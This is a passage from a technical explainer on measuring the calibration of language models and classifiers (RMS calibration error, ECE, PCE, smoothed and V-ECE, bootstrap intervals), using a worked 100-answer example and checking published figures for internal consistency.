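$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

In the example, the four terms are 0.00225, 0.0005, 0.00675 and 0.016. They add up to 0.0255, whose square root is about 0.16. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so RMS calibration error exceeds ECE whenever the gaps differ in size.

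Because it uses squares, this score is also related to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. DeGroot and Fienberg split the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. As *AugMix* explains, the calibration part is the square of the RMS calibration error, and the refinement part is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy at each level of confidence. If the answers within each bin of the example all have the same confidence, the refinement part is 0.205 and the Brier score is 0.0255 + 0.205 = 0.2305.

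RMS calibration error has become common for language models through *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions that asks models for a confidence from 0% to 100%. Papers that cite the benchmark for this score do not all compute it the same way. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, used a released program on 398 answers with the bin setting at 40. In *AssertBench*, that setting is the number of answers per bin. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites the benchmark but describes 20 equal-width bins.

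Like ECE, RMS calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured an error of 34% for o3 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the model was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 20.3%. On GSM8k, a set of simple math problems, the error was 24%, but the model was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 84% and an accuracy of 96.7%.

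### Checking published figures

If the bins and weights are the same, the scores always come in the same order:

$$|\text{mean gap}| \le \text{ECE} \le \text{RMS} \le \text{MCE}.$$

In the example they are 0.10, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.20. A reader can use this order to spot figures that do not belong together. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE and RMS side by side. For one version of Gemma 2 2B, ECE is 0.317 and RMS is 0.071. RMS cannot be smaller than ECE when both use the same bins and weights, so the two columns must come from different calculations, and a reader cannot use one to interpret the other.

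Han and colleagues' figures for *Humanity's Last Exam* have a similar problem. OpenAI's o1 had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0%, so its RMS calibration error should have been at least about 85%, but the reported value is 83%. The figures for o3-mini and o4-mini are also too low by more than rounding can explain. A program that skipped a bin could cause this. If every bin had a gap of 85 percentage points, omitting 100 of 2,500 answers from the sum without adjusting the weights would lower the result to about 83%. The discrepancy is small compared with the models' overconfidence, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

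Papers also use different scales. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report ECE from 0 to 1, while *Humanity's Last Exam* reports RMS calibration error as a percentage. On the 0-to-100 scale, the example has an ECE of 15, an MCE of 20 and an RMS calibration error of about 16. A value above 1 has to be a percentage, but 0.8 could mean 0.8% or 80%, and readers can tell which only from the other values in the table or the text. Kängsepp and colleagues also define a squared version of ECE without the square root. It is 0.0255 for the example, and converting it to squared percentage points requires multiplying by 10,000 instead of 100.

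Column headings often leave out both the scale and the formula. The TorchMetrics function documented in *Calibration Error* can compute ECE, MCE or RMS calibration error. A paper that reports only a "calibration error" from it could be using any of the three, although the default is ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The public leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page labels its column "Calib Err". The top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a value of 39 in that column, which is an RMS calibration error of 0.39. Its ECE with the same bins could be lower but not higher.

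## How bins and sample size change the result

Estimating ECE from bins and a limited number of answers introduces two errors. Wide bins make the score too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Bins with few answers make it too high, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. Using more bins reduces the first error but increases the second.

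### Cancellation in wide bins

The model in the 100-answer example has an ECE of 0.150 with ten bins. Five bins of width 0.2 give the same ECE, because they merge only the two highest bins, and the model is overconfident in both. Two bins divided at 0.5 lower the ECE to 0.130, because the underconfident answers around 0.65 then share a bin with the overconfident ones above 0.8. A single bin gives 0.100, which is the mean gap.

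Splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. To see why, let a and b be the differences between the expected and actual number of right answers in two bins. Merging the bins replaces |a| + |b| with |a + b|, which is smaller if a and b have opposite signs and the same otherwise. If finer bins give a higher score, the extra error may be real miscalibration that canceled out in the wider bins, or noise.

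### Noise in small bins

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives n independent answers, all with confidence c. The share it gets right is c on average, but in any one test it varies around c with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n). Unless n is small or c is close to 0 or 1, this variation roughly follows a normal distribution, for which the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Therefore

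$$E\,\bigl|\text{acc} - c\,\bigr| \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

For confidence c = 0.8 and n = 30 answers in a bin, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 0.073 and the expected absolute gap is 0.058. The measured ECE therefore averages almost 6 percentage points even though the true calibration error is 0. ECE uses absolute values, so positive and negative deviations don't cancel out over many tests.

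On average, PCE includes half of this noise, because a calibrated model's measured accuracy falls below its confidence by as much as it rises above it. The expected PCE in the example is therefore 0.029. In a single test with one bin, PCE is the whole gap if accuracy is below confidence, and 0 otherwise.

The noise depends on the number of answers per bin:

| Answers per bin | Noise in ECE, c = 0.5 | Noise in ECE, c = 0.8 | Noise in ECE, c = 0.95 |
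|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 250 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The expected noise in ECE is the weighted average of the expected noise in each bin. If the confidences are similar, a test with 300 answers in ten equal bins therefore has as much noise on average as a test with 30 answers in one bin. Halving the noise requires four times as many answers per bin.

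In the extreme case where every answer has its own bin, a right answer at confidence c has a gap of 1 − c and a wrong one has a gap of c. A calibrated model's expected ECE is then 2c(1 − c), or about 0.32 for confidences close to 0.8.

Noise adds most to ECE when the true gap between confidence and accuracy is small. In a bin with a large true gap, chance moves the measured gap up about as often as down, so the errors mostly average out. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a score by subtracting the ECE that a calibrated model would get by chance. In the 100-answer example, a calibrated model with the same confidences would have an ECE of about 0.056 on average, but subtracting this from 0.150 would not reliably give the model's true error.

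Comparing each bin's gap with the standard deviation expected of a calibrated model is more informative. In the example's two highest bins, the gaps are 2.3 and 5.8 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the two lower bins, the gaps are only 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the apparent underconfidence there could easily be noise.

### Small contests and repeated samples

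Many evaluations of reasoning models use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. Suppose a calibrated model answers six problems at each of the confidences 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Its expected ECE is about 0.06 with one bin and about 0.13 with five bins, and its expected PCE with five bins is about 0.065. An ECE of 0.10 on one contest is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. The ECE of 0.370 that Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 contest is much too large for noise of this size to explain.

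Evaluators often have a model answer each problem many times, but answers to the same problem are not independent. If a model always solves some problems and always fails the others, 32 attempts at each of 30 problems just repeat the same 30 results. Applying the formula for independent answers to all 960 attempts would then understate the noise, giving only 0.010 at a confidence of 0.8.

In most cases the attempts agree only partly. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two attempts at the same problem. For estimating accuracy, K problems with r attempts each are then worth

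$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Kr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, the 960 answers are worth about 58, and the noise is 0.042 instead of 0.010. Even with unlimited attempts, they would never be worth more than K/ρ = 60.

Repeated attempts still help measure how a model behaves on those 30 problems, but supporting a claim about competition mathematics in general requires more problems.

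### How large the bias is in simulations

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined effect of cancellation and noise. The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so they simulated data for which they could calculate it. Using the published outputs of ten image classifiers, they fitted one curve to the distribution of each classifier's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets from these curves for each sample size and compared the average score with the true value. Their results are for RMS calibration error, which for a calibrated model has about a quarter more noise in a single bin than ECE.

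The binned score could be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and answers. Larger samples needed more bins to minimize the bias. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, as expected from the noise calculation. With 5,000 answers, the score of a perfectly calibrated model could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 answers, a score of 12% could mean a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

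Equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. Most of the classifiers' confidences were close to 1, so the lower equal-width bins held few answers and were noisy. The advantage was smaller for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, because the confidences were more spread out. Many language models also give mostly high confidences, so the same reasoning applies to them. However, language models repeat round numbers when they state their confidence, and the simulations did not include this.

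Roelofs and colleagues also tested how many answers it takes to detect miscalibration while wrongly flagging a calibrated model only 5% of the time. They spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1 and set accuracy to a power of confidence. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. These numbers would differ for other distributions of confidence, but many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

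The bias can also lead to wrong decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, researchers used calibration scores to choose among three methods of correcting its confidences. The usual binned score led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, compared with seven for a score with an adaptive number of bins.

### Correcting the binned score

The adaptive score ECE-sweep starts with one equal-count bin and adds bins as long as accuracy doesn't fall from one bin to the next. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never decreases as its confidence rises, so any decrease must be noise. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for models trained to assign high probability to the right label. Their justification does not carry over to confidences that a language model states in words. A model that is right less often when it states 0.95 than when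 it states 0.85 would violate the assumption.

Another approach estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. This works for squared gaps, because the expected square of a measured gap is the square of the true gap plus the variance of the noise. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, give the corrected score as

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right].$$

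In the 100-answer example, this sum is 0.0164, which lowers the RMS calibration error from 0.160 to 0.128. The correction removes noise but not cancellation within bins. It can also produce a negative total, which evaluators usually replace with 0. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this correction with equal-count bins worked better than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models but worse for realistic, miscalibrated ones.

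No formula can completely remove the bias when calibration error is measured with absolute gaps. Berta and colleagues prove this for a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. If the model's true accuracy is θ, its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The expected value of any formula applied to n independent verdicts is a polynomial in θ, so its curve is smooth and cannot match that corner. No formula can therefore give the correct calibration error on average for every θ, however large n is.

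### Smoothed ECE

Smoothed ECE avoids bin boundaries by averaging over nearby confidences. Berta and colleagues describe a version that Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024. It takes the verdict minus the confidence for each answer, places this difference at the answer's confidence and spreads it over the surrounding values with a bell-shaped curve. The score is the area under the absolute value of the combined curve:

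$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t-c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right|dt.$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the confidence of answer i, y<sub>i</sub> is its verdict, and K<sub>σ</sub> is the bell-shaped curve with width σ. A program adjusts σ until σ equals the resulting score, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of bins. A small change in a confidence also can't make the score jump by moving an answer into another bin.

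The method assumes that answers with similar confidence have similar gaps. Where they don't, overconfidence and underconfidence still cancel within the width of the curve. This width can be large for a badly calibrated model, since a score of 0.3 means σ is 0.3. Smoothing does not remove noise either. If all 30 answers have confidence 0.8, smoothed ECE is the absolute mean gap, which has the same expected value of 0.058 for a calibrated model.

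### V-ECE

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, reduces noise by using separate data to decide the direction of each gap. The "V" stands for "variational", because the method expresses calibration error as the most that any correction of the confidences could gain. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the answers at random into five parts.
2. Use four parts to fit a model that predicts accuracy from confidence.
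3. For each answer in the fifth part, use the fitted model to decide whether answers at that confidence are overconfident or underconfident.
4. Record confidence minus verdict if they are overconfident, and verdict minus confidence if they are underconfident.
5. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once, and average the recorded values. If the average is negative, report 0.

If the fitted model gets every direction right, the average is an unbiased estimate of the true error. A wrong direction turns a positive contribution into a negative one. If the held-out answers look like the 100-answer example, the score is 0.150 when every direction is right. If the fitted model wrongly treats the ten answers at 0.35 as overconfident, their contribution changes from 0.015 to −0.015 and the score falls to 0.120.

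The expected score is therefore at most the true error, apart from a small upward effect from replacing negative averages with 0. This guarantee requires independent answers. An evaluator who samples several answers per question should keep all answers to the same question in one part of the data, so that the fitted model is not tested on questions used to fit it.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 classifiers that predict yes-or-no outcomes from tables of data. They kept the classifiers' real predictions but drew new outcomes from a realistic accuracy curve, so they knew the true error. The detailed results in the paper's appendix include these:

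| Score | Median estimate ÷ true error | Share of estimates above the true error | Correlation with true ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Smoothed ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |

The main text gives somewhat different figures for some of these, but the pattern is the same, with V-ECE usually too low and the other scores usually too high. V-ECE came closer to the true error, but ordinary ECE with equal-width bins ranked the models better. A score can overstate every model's error and still rank the models correctly if it overstates each by a similar amount.

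These classifiers were much better calibrated than many language models, with a median true calibration error of 0.012. Each had roughly 950 to 9,600 test outcomes, so the results do not show how V-ECE would perform on 30 problems, where it could learn the direction of the gaps from only 24.

### Confidence intervals

A single score does not show how much the result might change with a different set of questions. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true error. The word "confidence" in this term does not refer to the model's confidence. A method for 90% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true error in 90% of repeated experiments.

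The most common method is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws as many answers as there are in the data set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then recomputes the score, repeats both steps many times and takes the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Bootstrapping ECE adds resampling noise to the sampling noise already in the data. A calibrated model with 30 answers at 0.8 confidence has a true ECE of 0 but an average measured ECE of 0.058. Resampling doubles the variance of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the resampled scores average about 0.082. None of these scores can be negative, so the bootstrap interval tends to lie too high.

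Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, confirmed the problem in simulations with 100 answers each. When the true error was small, bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than the intended 90%. Their method gives an interval for RMS calibration error (the "ℓ2" in the title). It multiplies the differences between verdict and confidence for pairs of different answers in the same bin, instead of squaring the bin's gap. The noise in two independent answers averages out in the product, so it adds no bias. It also uses a separate calculation to decide whether the interval should include 0. In the simulations, the method's intervals contained the true error about as often as intended.

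The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. But the interval from their own method ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the data are also compatible with perfect calibration.

Sun and colleagues also tested four open language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics, using stated confidence. With 20 bins, the models had ordinary ECEs of 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Only the first, Llama-2-7b-chat, was significantly miscalibrated by their method. The noise formula gives an ECE of about 7% for a calibrated model with 100 answers at confidences around 0.8, spread evenly over five bins, which helps explain why the other three results were not significant. Those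 results do not establish that the three models are calibrated, especially with only 100 questions.

The guarantee from Sun and colleagues assumes independent answers, a gap between confidence and accuracy that changes smoothly with confidence, and confidences that cover the whole possible range. Stated confidences that cluster on a few round numbers don't cover the whole range, so the intervals are less reliable for language models than for classifiers. The questions must also be absent from the training data. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, its estimated calibration error fell, and with training images alone it was close to 0.

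### Resampling by question

When a model answers each question several times, the evaluator should resample questions instead of answers. For an AIME test with 32 attempts per problem, each resample draws 30 problems with replacement and keeps all 32 answers to each. The confidence interval then reflects the number of different problems. If several questions share a reading passage, the evaluator should resample whole passages with their questions, because the method assumes resampled units are independent.

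Bootstrap resampling by question accounts for dependence between answers to the same question, but it doesn't remove the bootstrap's upward bias for ECE and PCE. An interval for either measure that lies entirely above 0 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The method works well for the mean gap, which doesn't have this bias because positive and negative differences can cancel.

Simulating a calibrated model is a better check. The evaluator keeps the real confidences and bins but replaces each verdict with a simulated one, whose probability of being right equals the confidence. The average score over 1,000 repetitions estimates how much error noise alone produces. If at most 5% of the simulated scores reach the measured one, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. When the model attempts each question several times, a cautious version of the simulation draws one random number between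 0 and 1 per question and counts each answer as right if its confidence exceeds that number. This treats the attempts as fully dependent, so it tends to overstate the noise.

### Choosing bins and reporting sensitivity

No number of bins is right for every test, but this procedure is a reasonable default:

1. Choose the bins before looking at the scores.
2. Count questions, not repeated answers. With fewer than about 100, make the mean gap and its interval the main result.
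3. With more questions, use equal-count bins with at least 50 questions each, up to a maximum of 15 bins. Keep answers with the same confidence together.
4. Recompute ECE and PCE with half and twice as many bins, and with the ten or 15 equal-width bins that other papers use.
5. Report each score next to the average for a simulated calibrated model with the same confidences and bins.

The minimum of 50 questions per bin is a compromise. At a confidence of 0.8, it leaves noise of about 0.045, which is low enough to detect an ECE of 0.3 but not one of 0.03. Reducing the noise to 0.02 requires about 250 questions per bin.

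The 100-answer example shows how to read such a comparison, if each answer is to a different question:

| Bins containing answers | Measured ECE | Average ECE of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.056 |

The measured ECE is well above the calibrated model's average in every row, so the evidence of miscalibration does not depend on the bins. Going from one bin to four raises the measured ECE by 0.050, but it also raises the calibrated model's average by 0.028, so the increase is weak evidence that the wide bins were hiding underconfidence. The evidence for overconfidence overall is stronger, because the mean gap of 0.10 is 2.8 times the standard deviation expected for a calibrated model.

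## Counting only the overconfident bins

PCE uses the same bins and weights as ECE, but it adds up only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Ma and colleagues define it by a formula equivalent to

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \text{conf}(B_m) > \text{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

N is still the total number of answers, including those in bins the sum leaves out. In a spreadsheet, the evaluator computes confidence minus accuracy for each bin, replaces negative results with 0, and takes the weighted average as before.

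The rest of ECE, from the bins in which accuracy exceeds confidence, is the underconfident part. The 100-answer example divides as follows:

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Share of answers | Contribution to PCE | Contribution to underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0 |
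| **0.80** | **0.70** | **1.00** | **0.125** | **0.025** |

In the two upper bins, the model gave 12.5 fewer correct answers than its confidence implied, and in the two lower bins it gave 2.5 more.

### Recovering PCE from ECE and the mean gap

Every bin with a gap belongs to either PCE or the underconfident part, which we can call U. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} = \text{PCE} + U.$$

The mean gap also depends on these two numbers. Mean confidence over the whole set is the weighted average of the bins' mean confidences, and overall accuracy is the weighted average of their accuracies. The mean gap is therefore the weighted average of confidence minus accuracy, with the signs kept. The overconfident bins add PCE to it and the underconfident bins subtract U:

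$$\text{mean gap} = \text{PCE} - U.$$

Adding the two equations and dividing by 2 gives

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{mean gap}}{2}.$$

In the example, PCE is (0.150 + 0.100)/2 = 0.125. Subtracting the mean gap instead of adding it gives the underconfident part, 0.025. A reader can compute PCE for any paper that reports ECE, mean confidence and accuracy for the same answers. The formula requires an ECE computed from each bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, because with midpoints the signed gaps no longer add up to the mean gap. The formula also works for figures averaged over several runs, if they all come from the same runs.

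In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini, which they label GPT-4o, on 336 trivia questions and obtained its confidence with the P(True) method. Its accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.141. The researchers had chosen questions so that the confidences were spread evenly over four bins from 0 to 1, which means the mean confidence must have been close to 0.5. The mean gap was therefore about −0.13 and PCE about 0.01, so nearly all of the ECE came from underconfidence.

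If the mean gap is negative, PCE is less than half of ECE. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues and was underconfident on every type of question, so its PCE was below 0.035.

The choice of bins affects PCE half as much as it affects ECE. The mean gap does not depend on the bins, so by the formula, any change in ECE from rebinning the same answers is split equally between PCE and the underconfident part. In the example, ECE is 0.100 with one bin, 0.130 with two and 0.150 with four, while PCE is 0.100, 0.115 and 0.125. Cancellation between overconfident and underconfident answers within wide bins therefore still lowers PCE.

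### Upper and lower limits

These equations imply that PCE can never exceed ECE and can never be lower than the mean gap. Accuracy sets two further limits.

Positive calibration error (PCE) cannot exceed the error rate, 1 − accuracy. Confidence is at most 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most that bin's error rate. The sum of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is therefore at most the error rate of the whole set. A model that gets 90% of its answers right has a PCE of at most 0.10, even if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

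The second limit is on the underconfident part of ECE, which cannot exceed accuracy because confidence is at least 0. PCE must therefore be at least ECE minus accuracy. This bound is useful on hard benchmarks, where accuracy is low. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, before their training, had an accuracy of 18.3% on the 2025 AIME and an ECE of 0.665, computed from its stated confidence. Its PCE must have been at least 0.482, so the model was very overconfident regardless of how its confidences were distributed.

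### Whether PCE corrects for rising accuracy

Ma and colleagues introduced PCE to describe overconfidence better, because ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves" during reinforcement learning. A simple case shows that PCE can decrease in the same trivial way.

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and its accuracy a is below q. All the answers fall into one overconfident bin, so

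$$\text{ECE} = \text{PCE} = q - a.$$

If training raises a model's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45 but leaves its confidence at 0.95, both expected and positive calibration error fall from 0.65 to 0.50.

ECE is the sum of PCE and an underconfident part. If accuracy rises in some bins and falls in none while the confidences stay the same, no overconfident gap grows and no underconfident gap shrinks. ECE therefore falls by no more than PCE does, and it may even rise. For example, if a model's confidence is always 0.8 and its accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.9, PCE falls from 0.10 to 0 while ECE stays at 0.10.

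PCE measures only errors in the direction of overconfidence. Suppose further training raises the confidence of the ten least confident answers in the 100-answer example from 0.35 to their true accuracy of 0.50, and changes nothing else. ECE falls from 0.150 to 0.135, which a reader could mistake for a reduction in overconfidence. PCE stays at 0.125 because the model is as overconfident as before.

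### Published PCE values that exceed ECE

Some of the PCE values that Ma and colleagues published do not fit their own formula. The clearest cases involve Qwen3-8B after training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. The results with confidence from output probabilities are as follows (AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions):

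| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | ECE ÷ PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.904 | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.52 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.425 | 0.370 | 0.505 | 0.73 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.292 | 0.469 | 0.556 | 0.84 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.761 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.58 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.639 | 0.264 | 0.370 | 0.71 |

PCE is higher than ECE on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, ECE is 0.370 and PCE is 0.505, so the underconfident bins would have to contribute −0.135 to ECE, which is impossible because a sum of absolute gaps can't be negative.

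Before GRPO, the same model had an accuracy of 0.275, an ECE of 0.461 and a PCE of 0.431 on AIME 2024. Training appears to have lowered ECE while raising PCE. That contrast would justify a separate score for overconfidence, but it depends on a PCE value that the printed formula cannot produce.

Averaging does not explain the discrepancy. Ma and colleagues repeated evaluations on the smaller benchmarks four times and averaged the results, but if PCE is no higher than ECE in each run, its average cannot be higher than ECE's either. The differences are also far too large to come from rounding.

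Using finer bins for PCE than for ECE could produce a higher PCE in some cases, but it can't explain the PCE of 0.104 on MATH-500. PCE can't exceed the model's error rate, whatever bins are used, and the error rate there is 0.096.

The program may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers. In the 100-answer example, 70 answers are in overconfident bins, so the result would be 0.125/0.70 = 0.179, which is higher than the ECE of 0.150. Such a score measures the average gap where the model is overconfident, regardless of how often that happens. If one wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 were the only answer in an overconfident bin, and 999 others were in underconfident bins, the score would be 0.9, while the printed formula would give a PCE of 0.0009.

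If this is what happened, the last column of the table gives the largest possible share of answers in overconfident bins, which is 73% on AIME 2024 and 52% on MATH-500. These shares are possible, but other parts of the same results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. With the smaller denominator, PCE is the average gap in the overconfident bins, and ECE is a weighted average of that gap and the average gap in the underconfident bins. A PCE below ECE would then mean that the average gap is larger in the underconfident bins.

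For the untrained model with stated confidence on AIME 2025, PCE was 0.624 and ECE was 0.665. For the smaller denominator to explain this difference, the underconfident bins would need an average gap above 0.665. The model would then have to be right more than two-thirds of the time on answers it gave less than about one-third confidence. This is unlikely for a model that got 18.3% right overall and tended to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The smaller denominator may explain some of the published values, but probably not all of them.

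Ma and colleagues may instead have computed ECE and PCE from different sets of confidences or answers. After GRPO, the average PCE over the five benchmarks was 0.362 with output probabilities and 0.363 with stated confidence, while the average ECEs were 0.248 and 0.372. The two PCEs could be so close because their calculations shared some data. The match could also be a coincidence, since the untrained model's average PCEs differed more, at 0.312 and 0.426.

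The ECE values may be wrong as well. In a separate experiment that the paper describes as using AIME 2024, GRPO raised the model's mean confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so with the table's accuracy of 0.425, a mean confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.555. But it is unclear which answers the 0.98 describes, because the paper reports that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 in this experiment, and its main results give those values as averages over all five benchmarks, not for AIME 2024. An error in ECE alone would also not resolve the MATH-500 problem.

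Ma and colleagues have released their code, and recomputing both scores from one file of confidences and verdicts would settle the question. Until someone does this, the denominator explanation is a conjecture, and the published PCE values are not safe to compare with those from other papers. The evidence that the models are overconfident does not depend on the PCE values. In one case, for example, the lower limit of 0.482 comes from ECE and accuracy.

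### PCE and the mean gap

Several other scores also show the direction of miscalibration. These are their values for the 100-answer example:

| Score | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PCE | 0.125 | Gaps in overconfident bins |
| Mean gap | 0.100 | Gaps in overconfident bins minus gaps in underconfident bins |
| Overconfidence error | 0.114 | Gaps in overconfident bins, each multiplied by the bin's confidence |
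| V-ECE's overconfidence term | 0.140 | Gaps where the model is too sure that an answer is right or too sure that it is wrong |

The mean gap is easier to compute and interpret than ECE or PCE. It needs no bins, and random variation does not bias it upward, as it does the other two. It differs from PCE only in subtracting the gaps in underconfident bins, so all three measures are equal for a model that is overconfident at every level.

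PCE adds information when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. If a model gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.5, and 70% of each half are right, the mean gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0. Its PCE is 0.10, and the underconfident part of its ECE is also 0.10.

The same example shows that a model can have a positive PCE without being overconfident on balance. When the mean gap is 0, PCE is half of ECE. Even a model that is underconfident on balance can have a substantial PCE. For example, if its ECE is 0.30 and its mean gap is −0.10, its PCE is 0.10.

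### Overconfidence error

One-sided calibration scores are older than the name PCE. Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, describe a score called overconfidence error (OE), which they attribute to a 2019 paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues. Its formula is

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr).$$

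Without the factor conf(B<sub>m</sub>), this would be PCE. In the 100-answer example, the bin at 0.85 contributes 0.85 × 0.045 = 0.038 and the bin at 0.95 contributes 0.95 × 0.080 = 0.076, for a total of 0.114. The names of such scores are unreliable. Ma and colleagues themselves label PCE as "PECE" in one table, so comparing formulas is a more reliable way to find earlier work.

The extra factor gives overconfidence more weight when the stated confidence is high. Suppose one model always states 0.95 and is right 75% of the time, and another always states 0.30 and is right 10% of the time. Both have a PCE of 0.20, but their overconfidence errors are 0.19 and 0.06. This weighting is reasonable if users act only on high-confidence answers, since they would reject the second model's answers anyway. It is misleading if the confidences feed into a calculation, such as the expected loss from relying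 on an answer, in which an error of 0.20 matters equally at any confidence level.

The confidence factor also makes the score harder to interpret. An overconfidence error of 0.114 cannot be read as 11.4 percentage points, and subtracting it from ECE does not give the underconfident part. In the example, the subtraction gives 0.036, but the underconfident part is 0.025. A reader also cannot calculate the overconfidence error from ECE and the mean gap. The overconfidence error is still a lower bound on PCE, because multiplying a gap by a confidence of at most 1 cannot increase the gap.

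For GPT-4o mini on the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues report an overconfidence error of 0.008 alongside the ECE of 0.141. PCE is therefore at least about 0.008, which is consistent with the rough estimate of 0.01 from the mean gap. Two older models had much larger overconfidence errors on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.104 and an overconfidence error of 0.064, and PaLM 2 had 0.154 and 0.098. PaLM 2's ECE is similar to GPT-4o mini's, but PaLM 2 was mostly overconfident, while GPT-4o mini was almost entirely underconfident.

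### V-ECE's one-sided terms

Berta and colleagues also divide calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, and V-ECE can estimate each part without bins. The two parts add up to the total calibration error, just as PCE and its underconfident counterpart do. However, the same error can count as overconfident under one definition and underconfident under the other, because Berta and colleagues define overconfidence for predictions of a yes-or-no event.

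A model that gives an event a probability above 0.5 favors "yes", and it is overconfident if the event happens less often than predicted. Below 0.5, it favors "no", and it is overconfident if the event happens more often than predicted. People usually read rain forecasts the same way.

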